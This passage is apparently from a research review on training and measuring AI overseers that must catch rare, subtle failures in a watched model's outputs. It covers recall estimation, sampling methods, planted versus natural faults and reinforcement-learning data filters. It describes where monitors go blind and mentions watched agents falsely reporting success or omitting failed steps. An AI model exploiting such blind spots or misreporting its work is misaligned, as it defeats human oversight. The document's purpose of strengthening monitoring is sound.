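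Errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Correct verdicts did not spread much either, as graders that knew the answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

Errors that followed a visible pattern did spread. When a grader rewarded wrong answers for being long, about two-thirds of the effect carried over to new questions. A watched model might likewise generalise from faults its overseer misses if they share a recognisable form, such as leaving a failed step out of a report. Yue and Vance did not test this. They studied short factual answers, found two lost categories of question, and limited how far the models could drift from their starting point.

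Wrongly rejecting good answers does not always have lasting effects. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers in one common format. The models learned to avoid the format and eventually scored about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. By contrast, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy close to zero. The trivia models may have suffered more from wrong rejections because they could earn half a point by refusing, while the arithmetic models had to keep looking for an answer the checker would accept.

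### What this means for a filter applied once

None of these studies filtered an overseer's training data by difficulty, so what follows is inference. A filter applied once, before training, relies on there being no change in what the overseer can recognise or in which failures the watched model makes. Measuring pass rates again during training accounts for changes in the overseer, but not for changes in the watched model if the pool still contains only old outputs.

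Suppose a watched model produces 10,000 outputs before it improves and 10,000 after. Its overseer catches 90% of obvious faults and 1% of subtle ones.

| | At the start | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 900 | 60 |
| Subtle faults | 100 | 40 |
| Missed faults | 189 | 46 |
| Recall | 81% | 54% |

If the developers train on the first batch and drop every item on which all eight rollouts gave the same result, about 513 obvious faults and eight subtle ones will remain. Subtle faults then make up 1.5% of the faulty training items, but 40% of the faults the overseer later has to catch. Losing the discarded items matters mainly if the overseer could have learned from them later or through another training method.

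The 12 trivia questions made up 1.6% of the training set but determined how Llama treated a whole category, which suggests that a small group of items can matter. But Llama could already name those capitals and only had to learn whether to do so. An overseer that has to learn to recognise a new kind of fault might need many more examples.

The filter could also become less harmful as the watched model improves. If obvious faults become rare, an overseer needs less practice on them, so dropping the items it has mastered matters little. The subtle faults in the original pool might disappear too, in which case keeping them would have brought little benefit.

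Retraining an overseer on new outputs from the improved model can make it lose the ability to detect faults that the model has stopped making. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) tested this with small classifiers that checked whether programs for processing heart signals stayed within time and memory limits. After the models that designed the programs had improved, their outputs contained few or no violations of these limits. The researchers then retrained the classifiers on the new outputs with correct labels.

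In one of four settings, after retraining, the chance that a classifier ranked an acceptable program above a violating one fell from 100% to 77% on the original models' programs. Adding an equal number of older outputs to the retraining data kept that chance at 100% in all four settings. Older failures can return if developers change the watched model or its instructions, so an overseer may need examples of both old and new failures.

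Cieślak and Łubiński also show that a checker's falling test score can be a poor reason to retrain it. In their example, a checker tests one requirement perfectly but is scored on how well it separates successful outputs from all failures. If q is the share of failures that meet that requirement, the checker's score is 1 − q/2. As the watched model masters the requirement, q approaches 1 and the score approaches 0.5, the same as guessing, even though the checker still tests the requirement perfectly.

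## How can recall on rare failures be measured?

To measure an overseer's recall on rare failures, developers can test each failure type separately, at a fixed false alarm rate, on enough known failures for a reliable result. The main difficulty is finding enough failures. If one output in 10,000 contains a failure, it takes about 3 million randomly sampled outputs to show that an overseer misses less than 1% of the failures. Developers can reduce that number by sampling suspicious outputs more often or by planting faults, but both methods can make recall look higher than it is.

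### Why ordinary scores hide missed failures

Suppose a rare type makes up 5% of all failures, and an overseer catches 95% of the common faults but only 10% of the rare ones. Then

overall recall = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075

or about 91%. If the overseer lost its remaining skill on the rare type, overall recall would fall only to 90.25%. In a test with 200 failures, chance alone typically moves overall recall by about two percentage points, so a developer would not notice the loss. Reporting recall for each type separately would reveal it, just as it revealed the blind spots of the guard models in MOOD.

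Low prevalence also reduces precision, the share of flags that are real failures. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a failure, and an overseer has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. In a million outputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 sound outputs, so its precision would be 90/10,089, or 0.9%. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

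Ignoring prevalence in this way is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, avoids it by calculating precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. That is the rate of malicious requests from users, a rough substitute for the unknown rate of misbehavior by models. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that just met both conditions would have a false alarm rate of 2.8%. If 1 in 10,000 cases were unethical, about one in 370 of that monitor's flags would be correct.

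A third problem is that a perfect score on a few failures is only weak evidence of a low miss rate. An overseer with a true miss rate of m catches all of n known failures with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. After a perfect score, the 95% upper bound on m is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n.

| Known failures, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Random outputs needed at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 |
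|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 200,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 500,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |

If the overseer misses one failure, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 470 failures instead of 300. Someone also has to label all the sampled outputs correctly, because the failures are not known in advance.

Published tests are often much smaller. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Splitting the 52 actions by type would give an even wider range for each type.

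Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for the number of random labels. If R is the recall, ε the prevalence and w the standard error that the developer will accept, then

labels needed = R(1 − R) / (w²ε)

For a recall of 90% and a standard error of three percentage points, this comes to 100 failures, or a million labels at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The formula for accuracy is the same without ε, so measuring an accuracy of 90% just as precisely takes only 100 labels.

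The phrase "±5% at 95% confidence", familiar from opinion polls, can therefore mislead. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of statistics in legal document review, points out that the phrase just means a random sample of 385. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample that size has only a 4% chance of containing any failures.

### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

Many overseers give each output a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which outputs are flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound output. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

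AUC is popular because it needs no threshold, but it averages recall over all false alarm rates, including ones nobody would accept. Suppose a hypothetical overseer A recognises half of the failures with certainty and scores the rest no differently from sound outputs. A second, overseer B, scores all failures slightly higher than sound outputs, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

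| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false alarm rate | 50% | 1.6% |

Privacy researchers ran into this problem with membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined a simple attack that guessed correctly 60% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified none of the training examples. Its accuracy came from recognising examples that had not been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or lower and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make results at low false alarm rates visible. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks that both had an AUC of about 0.81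 but performed very differently at low false alarm rates.

The choice of measure can change which training data looks best. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam emails from one to ten examples of spam, with either equally few ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. On similar emails, the extra ordinary emails improved both AUC and recall at a 1% false alarm rate. On text messages, which were not in the training data, they raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 percentage points. These differences are small and averaged over five probes, so they show only that the two measures can disagree.

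In the same experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim filtered the test set by difficulty. They kept only spam that the underlying model recognised as spam when asked, because they wanted to test the probes rather than the model's knowledge. That suits their question, but the measured recall doesn't cover spam that the model itself would miss. A developer who filtered an overseer's test items by pass rate would likewise exclude the subtle failures from the measurement.

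Developers can also measure recall when the overseer flags a fixed share of outputs, which suits a team that can review only a limited number of flags a day. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used this measure for false success, in which an agent reports finishing a task it did not finish. On customer-service tasks, no language-model judge had an AUC above 0.65, while simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. At the same flag rate, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge, though they had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark.

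Fixing either rate prevents a monitor from scoring well simply by flagging more outputs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, lower miss rates tended to come with higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). However, measuring very low false alarm rates takes many sound outputs. With 1,000 sound outputs, a single one determines where the 0.1% threshold falls.

### Sampling suspicious outputs more often

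Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and labelling a random sample from each. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the calculation. If stratum s contains Nₛ outputs, and reviewers find rₛ failures among the nₛ outputs they label, then

estimated failures in stratum s = Nₛ × rₛ / nₛ

Estimated recall is the estimated number of failures in the strata that the overseer flagged, divided by the estimated number in all strata. In this invented example, a second detector picks out some suspicious outputs that the overseer did not flag.

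| Stratum | Outputs | Labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the overseer | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 90 |
| Suspicious only to the second detector | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| All others | 970,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 90/110, or 82%. Without the weights it would be 9/10, or 90%. The estimates differ because a failure found in the second stratum represents twice as many outputs as one found in the first.

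The estimate is least reliable in the last stratum. If the reviewers had found one failure there, it would have counted as 970 failures, and estimated recall would have been 8%. They found none among the 1,000 outputs they labeled, but the stratum could still contain about 2,900 failures, in which case recall would be only 3%. To rule out ten or more failures there, they would have to label about 250,000 of the stratum's outputs. Stratified sampling is therefore most useful when the second detector catches nearly everything that the overseer misses. If both miss the same failures, those failures fall in the largest stratum, where reviewers label the smallest share of outputs.

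Stratified sampling makes recall estimates more precise when the strata are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a method for finding paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its meetings with firms. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten strata, rather than using random sampling, reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

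*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor second detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decision on each sampled item. That argument applies to the estimated number of failures in each stratum. Estimated recall is a ratio of two such estimates, so it is biased in small samples.

Importance sampling does the same job without fixed groups. Let p(x) be the chance of drawing output x in ordinary random sampling, and q(x) the chance the developer actually gives it, which is higher if the output looks suspicious. Each sampled output has the weight

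w = p(x) / q(x)

If y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the overseer flagged the output and 0 otherwise, then

estimated recall = Σ w·y·f / Σ w·y

An output that the developer makes 50 times more likely to appear has a weight of 1/50, while one made a tenth as likely has a weight of 10. A single unexpected failure of the second kind therefore counts as much as 500 of the first. Every output that might contain a failure needs some chance of selection, because if q(x) is zero for outputs that look harmless, weighting cannot recover the failures among them.

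*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified sampling with importance sampling by drawing suspicious items more often within each stratum. Efficiency is defined as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method being tested. On handwritten digits that a classifier misread about 1% of the time, the combination was nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels. On breast cancer data, the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

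They prove that the combination beats either stratified sampling or importance sampling alone under conditions that fail when the suspicion scores are misleading enough. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone had an efficiency of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the combination. They estimated overall error rates rather than recall, and the lowest error rate in their data was 0.44%, which is 44 times the prevalence in the example above.

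### What legal document review has learned

Lawyers have long faced the same measurement problem in large court cases, where one side may have to find every relevant document among millions and both sides want to know what share the search found. Webber describes a search that retrieved 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and missed another 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it left behind. True recall was 25%, but when reviewers labelled 100 documents from each group, estimated recall averaged 31%.

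The estimate was too high on average because the small sample of unretrieved documents sometimes contained very few relevant ones. About 5% of the time it would contain none, and estimated recall would be 100%. Webber notes that this bias gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to take a small sample. Reporting a confidence interval reduces that incentive, because the interval widens as the sample shrinks. The common interval based on a normal curve was often too narrow, so Webber recommends a method that models the number of relevant documents separately for retrieved and unretrieved documents.

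Some reviews use another measure, elusion, the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant. For rare failures, it is misleading in the same way as accuracy. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an overseer that never flagged anything would have an elusion of only 0.01%.

Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result adds another bias. Many legal reviews continue until estimated recall first reaches a target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that true recall is then below the target on average. In the paper's simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, expected recall at the stopping point is about 45%. The same could happen to a developer who adjusts an overseer, retests it on the same few failures and stops as soon as it passes. The paper's stopping rules correct for the repeated checks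 but assume that the labels in the sample are right.

Reviewers can also estimate recall without labelling a sample of the unretrieved documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a rule that adds up a model's estimated probabilities that documents are relevant. If A is the total for the documents already reviewed and B is the total for the rest, estimated recall is A/(A + B). This works if the model is well calibrated, so that about 1% of documents with a probability of 0.01 really are relevant. Using an overseer's own probabilities this way would be dangerous, because an overseer that gives subtle failures a probability near zero adds almost nothing to B for them, so the failures it misses barely lower its estimated recall.

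### Failures that no reviewer recognises

All of these sampling methods count a failure only if a reviewer recognises it, and reviewers can miss many. In one experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), 140 tables of scientific data each contained a planted fault. A set of fixed checks flagged 92 of the tables, an AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Neither flagged any of the 20 tables in which some values in one column had been shuffled among the rows.

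Dong had planted the faults, so the auditor's true recall was known to be 65/140, or 46%. If the faults had been natural, someone relying on these two methods would have known of only 112, none of them shuffled columns, and would have estimated the auditor's recall at 65/112, or 58%.

Statisticians can estimate how many failures reviewers have overlooked from how often their findings overlap. If f₁ is the number of failures that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found, Chao's estimator puts the number that nobody found at

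f₁² / (2f₂)

If reviewers find 20 failures once (f₁) and ten twice (f₂), the estimate is that they missed another 20. The method assumes that reviewers work independently, and it underestimates the number missed when some failures are much harder to find than others. Failures that no reviewer could recognise don't affect f₁ or f₂, so the estimate leaves them out.

Dong's main experiment used hidden tests, rather than reviewers, to decide which programs were faulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. A program counted as defective if it passed the tests the model could see but failed the hidden ones. This produced 110 defective programs, and Dong drew 150 correct ones for comparison. An auditor from a different company, GPT-5.6 Terra, then read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if any reading found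 a fault serious enough to block the program.

| Auditor and number of readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Three auditor models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with an extra instruction, eight readings | 60.9% | 36.7% |

The extra instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the auditor's recall more than pooling three models did, at about the same false alarm rate. The recall figures apply only to faults that the visible tests had missed, which are harder to detect than the average fault.

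Repeated readings kept finding new faults, although each one added less. The eighth reading added 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 110 defective programs were flagged in exactly one reading. The gain also depends on how much an auditor's verdicts vary. A second auditor, which ran with almost no randomness, gained only 1.8 points between its first and eighth readings. Twenty readings therefore find fewer faults than 20 independent ones would.

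After the 20 pooled readings, 57 of the defective programs were still unflagged. Like never-solved training items, they may still be detectable, since a fault that an auditor notices 5% of the time has a 36% chance of going unnoticed in 20 independent readings. When Dong added more auditors and instructions, for a total of 40 readings, the number of unflagged programs fell to 32.

Many of the remaining misses may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the auditors' ability. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 programs, the problem description did not make clear which answer the hidden tests expected. No person checked those ratings, and some auditor eventually flagged many programs of this kind. Still, as in SWE-Gym, an apparent failure can come from an unclear task.

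Mislabeled examples can also inflate the false alarm rate. In an experiment on scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be sound. Dong read the 12 flags and found that eight had identified real mistakes in how the reports were constructed, which lowers the false alarm rate from 16% to about 5%. Labeling errors like these would make a threshold set at a 0.1% false alarm rate meaningless.

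The statistical intervals can also be too narrow. Dong resampled whole problems because several defective programs often came from the same problem and so were not independent. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was 3%, which is in the range of low miss rates on rare failures.

### Planted faults and natural faults

Planting faults is the easiest way to get hundreds of examples of a rare type, and the developer knows where each one is. The main drawback is that planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that automatically inserted software bugs may contain odd variable names or steps that do not fit the rest of the program.

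*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly compared natural and planted bugs in code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug made by a language model, and a version with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models reviewed one version at a time. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than planted ones. The models wrongly rejected correct versions about equally often in both comparisons, so the difference did not come from how readily they flagged code. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they are in code that a model wrote to look right, whereas a planted change alters one visible symbol.

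Dong found a much larger gap, with the auditor flagging 90 of 92 planted faults in eight readings, compared with 33 of 110 natural ones. Some of the gap may reflect the tasks, because the two sets came from different programming problems. The planted faults had also gone through a selection process that the natural ones had not. The auditor flagged 11 of the 92 programs even before the faults were planted.

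Natural faults can be mislabeled. Mahmud found that six designs labeled as buggy worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the misses in the original set of 120 designs, because most reviewers had rightly accepted them. Wrong labels matter most when an overseer is good, because it makes few real misses and the false ones are then a larger share of the total.

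An overseer can also flag a faulty output for the wrong reason, which still counts toward recall. Mahmud checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct flags and found that 94% named the real defect. But one model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so many of its correct flags were probably luck. In Dong's study, the main auditor raised some concern about nine of the 110 defective programs in a single reading, and only five to seven of those concerns described the actual fault.

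The results do not support using a standard correction to estimate the miss rate on natural faults from the rate on planted ones. The natural rate was about three times the planted rate in Mahmud's comparison and about 30 times in Dong's (70% compared with 2%). A developer could estimate the ratio for a particular overseer by testing it on natural and planted faults of the same type, but natural examples of a rare type are scarce. The ratio may also change as the watched model improves, since the overseer can miss a larger share of the model's faults even while missing fewer in total.

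## Which training methods keep rare failures in the data?

Several training methods keep rare failures in an overseer's data or give them more influence, but most help only with failures the overseer already catches occasionally. If every rollout misses a fault, the overseer learns nothing from that item under GRPO, even if the item is weighted heavily or repeated many times. The overseer then needs information from outside its own attempts, such as a hint or a worked verdict. Researchers have tried most of these methods only on models that solve problems. None of the studies below measures how a method changes an overseer's recall on each type of failure.

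| Method | Evidence from | Does it help when every rollout misses the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | A judge of computer programs | Very little under GRPO |
| Re-sampling dropped items | Problem-solvers | Only if the overseer has improved since |
| Amplifying rare outcomes | Problem-solvers | No |
| More rollouts for uncertain items | Problem-solvers | Rarely |
| Hints and worked verdicts | Problem-solvers and judges | Yes |
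| Many sound examples with few failures | Probes | Yes, because probes learn from labels |
| Quotas | Image classifiers | Only with another source of signal |

### Learned weights instead of deletion

A filter in effect gives each training item a weight of 1 or 0. Qin and colleagues instead kept every item and learned a weight for each when they trained JURIST, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that picks the better of two computer programs. Its training problems were older and easier than the ones it would face in use, and the programs in the training set were written by weaker models. Hard problems made up 23% of the training set and 47% of the test set.

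Qin and colleagues therefore set aside a small "meta set" of newer problems, with programs by stronger models, and used it only to choose the weights. If φ stands for the judge's parameters, α for the item weights and L for the judge's loss on one item, the two levels of the method are

inner level: φ\*(α) = the φ that minimises Σ αᵢLᵢ(φ) over the training set

outer level: α\* = the α that minimises Σ Lⱼ(φ\*(α)) over the meta set

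An exact solution would mean training a new judge after every change in the weights. Instead, the procedure alternates between one training step for the judge and one adjustment of the weights, based on how the judge's step affected its loss on the meta set. Qin and colleagues show that each adjustment is a product of two factors:

change in αᵢ ∝ ψᵢ × aᵢ

The learning signal ψᵢ measures how strongly item i can still change the judge. The alignment aᵢ measures whether learning from that item also lowers the loss on the meta set. Two items with a pass rate of 0.5 have the same learning signal, but an item gains weight if training on it lowers the meta-set loss and loses weight if training on it raises that loss.

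Under GRPO, ψ is √(p(1 − p)), the same formula that favors items of intermediate difficulty. The weight of an item with a pass rate of 0.01 therefore changes only a fifth as fast as that of an item with a pass rate of 0.5 and the same alignment. At a pass rate of zero, the weight does not change, and even a large weight would have no effect because the item's update is zero. JURIST offsets this slightly by giving uniform groups a small fixed advantage. Learned weights should adapt to subtle failures more easily under DPO, because its signal is strongest on those items.

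The table shows how often the GRPO-trained judge's choice solved the problem, averaged over ten evaluations.

| Training data | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, equal weights | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Training set, learned weights | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| Meta set only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both sets pooled | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Training set after a domain filter | 82.2% | 66.9% |

The learned weights in the table apply to six domains, one for each combination of two programming websites and three difficulty levels. The domain filter randomly deleted items until the remaining 42.7% of the training set had the same mix of domains as the meta set. Deleting items to match the test conditions did worse than changing their weights, and worse than leaving the training set unchanged.

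The differences are small. The test has 61 hard problems, so the 2.6-point gain from learned weights amounts to one or two problems. The gain was statistically significant, but all ten evaluations sampled from the same trained judge, so another training run might give a different gain.

Qin and colleagues also tried fixed weights that gave every domain the same total influence. Averaged over programs from four models, accuracy on hard problems was 36.9% with fixed weights and 38.9% with learned ones. They argue that fixed weights cannot adjust to changes in learning signal and alignment as the judge trains. The fixed weights favored small domains rather than hard problems, so the comparison does not test the effect of simply giving hard problems more weight.

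Learning the weights lengthened training by only about 20%, from 13.3 to 16.0 hours on two GPUs. A developer could adapt the method to rare failures by filling the meta set with confirmed examples of them. In a run whose meta set contained only hard problems, the hard training problems had 1.7 to 1.8 times the alignment of the easy ones, which suggests that this adaptation could work.

If a failure type is absent from the meta set, nothing directly favors it. A failure type with few items also has little effect on its domain's weight, because the pull on that weight is summed over the domain's items in the batch. JURIST's results cannot show how serious these obstacles are, because they measure how often the judge picks a working program and don't separate its misses by kind of bug.

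### Bringing back dropped items

Developers can also keep the filter but return some dropped items to the training data. The recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* readmits hard math problems with a probability of 10% after a filter removes them.

In the earlier worked example, a zero-variance filter with eight rollouts dropped about 185 of 200 subtle faults. Under the 10% rule, about 18 of them would return on the next pass. If the overseer's pass rate on them were still 0.01, only one or two would produce mixed results. If practice on other faults had raised the pass rate to 0.3, about 17 would. Re-sampling can therefore show whether the overseer has become able to learn from an item, and it would take about 150 rollouts per pass, compared with almost 1,500 for retesting all 185.

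A low re-sampling rate works better for large groups of items than for rare ones. If the filter has dropped all five examples of a failure type, there is a 59% chance that none of them returns on a given pass. Retesting all five would take only 40 rollouts, so a developer could use a much higher rate for rare types. The rule also readmits only hard items, so a developer would need to retest mastered items too in order to notice when an overseer stops detecting a rare failure.

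The evidence comes from models trained to solve problems, and it does not isolate the effect of the filtering rule. The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model gained 7.3 points on the AIME 2025 exam over all its reinforcement learning stages, which included training on instructions, code and software repair as well as math.

### Amplifying rare outcomes

An item can survive the filter and still teach the overseer the wrong lesson. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse what happens when a model has several ways to be right and one of them is rare. Let μ be the pass rate, τ the chance that a rollout is correct in the rare way, and N the number of rollouts. The chance that a group has mixed results but contains no rollout of the rare kind is

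(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two terms subtract the zero-variance groups.

An overseer may often give the right answer but only rarely by finding the actual fault. Suppose it answers "faulty" half the time on the summing function from the first section, usually because of a variable name, and traces the loop correctly in only 2% of rollouts. The pass rate is 0.5, so every difficulty filter described so far would probably keep the item.

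| Rollouts per item | Chance of an update with no rollout that found the fault |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

With two rollouts in a group, the overseer often gets no update. With eight, it usually gets one, but the update reinforces complaints about variable names. The group is likely to include the correct reasoning only if it has many rollouts.

Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with GRPO. Groups of eight attempts per problem, a common choice, were worse for preserving rare solutions than groups of two or 32. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Accuracy on a single attempt rose with group size, from 36.2% to 37.3% to 39.2%.

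Their remedy, called F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − q)^γ

where q is the share of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. A group with one correct rollout in eight keeps 94% of its strength, while a group with seven keeps 35%. At groups of eight, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6% and the share solved in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, with no extra rollouts. Across three models and three training methods, the share solved in 256 attempts rose in all nine combinations, by an average of 3.9 points.

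Much of that benefit may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate, the model solved 69.2% of the problems in 256 attempts, nearly as many as with F-GRPO. It had solved 70.5% before any training, so F-GRPO seems mainly to have protected rare solutions the model already had.

F-GRPO would have mixed effects on an overseer. In the earlier pool of 10,000 items, subtle faults provided about 0.19% of the learning signal under GRPO. Under F-GRPO with γ at 0.5, their share would rise to 0.30%. But sound outputs, which the overseer usually judges correctly, would lose much more influence than faulty ones, so faulty items would provide about 6.0 times as much signal as sound ones, up from 3.7. That could push the overseer towards more false alarms. F-GRPO would also weaken the correction when the overseer misses a rare failure it usually catches.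 If it missed the failure in one of eight attempts, the advantage of that miss would shrink from −2.65 to −0.94.

In *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each update pairs a hard prompt that the model solves in about one of eight attempts with an easy prompt that it fails in about one of eight. The rare success and the rare failure then have equally large advantages with opposite signs.

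The same pairing could help keep an overseer's threshold stable. A developer could pair a faulty output that the overseer flags one time in eight with a sound output that it flags equally often. The rewards and penalties for random flags would then cancel out, so training would favor only flags related to the fault. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would not help with a fault that the overseer never flags.

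Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two prompts, one easy and one hard. The trained model solved 22.2% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 16.8% for a model trained on two prompts with highly variable past accuracy. Most of this difference came from the second pair making the model worse, since the untrained model had solved 21.5%. Three other easy-and-hard pairs reached between 23.3% and 27.7%, which is better evidence for the method. However, the hard prompts came from AIME 2025 itself, which may have raised the scores.

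Their method also gives wrong answers a penalty of λ = 100 before normalising the rewards. The resulting advantage of a correct rollout is

A = (1 + λ)(1 − p) / ((1 + λ)√(p(1 − p)) + ε)

where p is the share of correct rollouts and ε is one-millionth. Because ε is so small, the two factors of 1 + λ cancel almost exactly. Even so, training on the same two prompts gave 16.3% with ordinary GRPO and 22.2% with the larger penalty. Pang and colleagues suggest that numerical precision explains the effect, but variation between training runs seems more likely. If so, chance alone can produce a difference as large as their main result.

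### More rollouts for uncertain items

Extra rollouts make a rare success more likely, but giving them to every item takes a lot of compute. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* introduces VIGOR, which divides a fixed number of rollouts unevenly across a batch. Every item gets two rollouts. The half of the items whose rewards vary most then get four more, the top half of those get another eight, and the top half of those get another 16. An item selected in every round gets 30 rollouts, although the average is still eight.

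In tests on problem-solvers, VIGOR reached a target accuracy on math with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than ordinary GRPO. On programming problems, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer rollouts and raised the share of problems solved from 44.0% to 45.7%.

VIGOR is poorly suited to subtle failures because it relies so heavily on two rollouts. Two rollouts give one right and one wrong answer half the time for an item with a pass rate of 0.5, but only 2% of the time for an item with a pass rate of 0.01. The harder item therefore usually gets more rollouts only if it wins a tie. In a check on math problems, only 7.9% of the items that VIGOR had put on the low budget had highly varied results. This shows that VIGOR rarely overlooks items of intermediate difficulty, but it is little evidence about items that the model almost always fails. The paper's examples of neglected prompts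 include hard problems on which the model consistently used the wrong mathematics.

A developer could instead give extra rollouts to particular failure types. In the worked example, giving each of the 200 subtle faults the 229 rollouts from Knapsack RL's calculation would increase total rollouts per pass by about 55%. For a type with 20 examples, the increase would be about 6%. The developer would need labels that identify the failure type, and some of the rare successes would still be lucky guesses.

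### Hints and worked verdicts

If an overseer never catches a fault, someone else can give it part of the answer. *POPE* (2026) describes giving a model the first part of a correct solution to a hard problem and letting it finish. Some rollouts then succeed, and reinforcement learning can reward them. The training data also includes the same problems without the hint, so that the model learns to solve them unaided. On a set of hard training problems, models trained this way solved 10% more than models trained with standard reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

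*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to produce examples for supervised training. A reasoning model attempts a problem while a second model, the tutor, compares its progress with a reference solution. If the attempt stalls, the tutor deletes everything after the last useful step, adds a hint and lets the reasoning model continue. The mildest hint only names the next goal, and the strongest includes the completed step where the model is stuck. A smaller model then learns from the finished solution.

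This workflow, called SPLICE, produced accepted solutions for 2,130 of 2,500 problems. The reasoning model had solved 768 of them without a hint. On the remaining 370 problems, it ignored or contradicted every hint, even the strongest. Because the model so often ignored inserted text, Mahdavi and colleagues temporarily blocked words such as "Wait" and "Actually" after each hint.

| Training examples for the smaller model | AIME accuracy | Average proof score (out of 7) |
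|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 unaided attempts, right or wrong | 60.6% | 0.97 |
| The 768 correct unaided attempts | 59.9% | 1.04 |
| 2,009 accepted SPLICE solutions | 64.4% | 1.15 |

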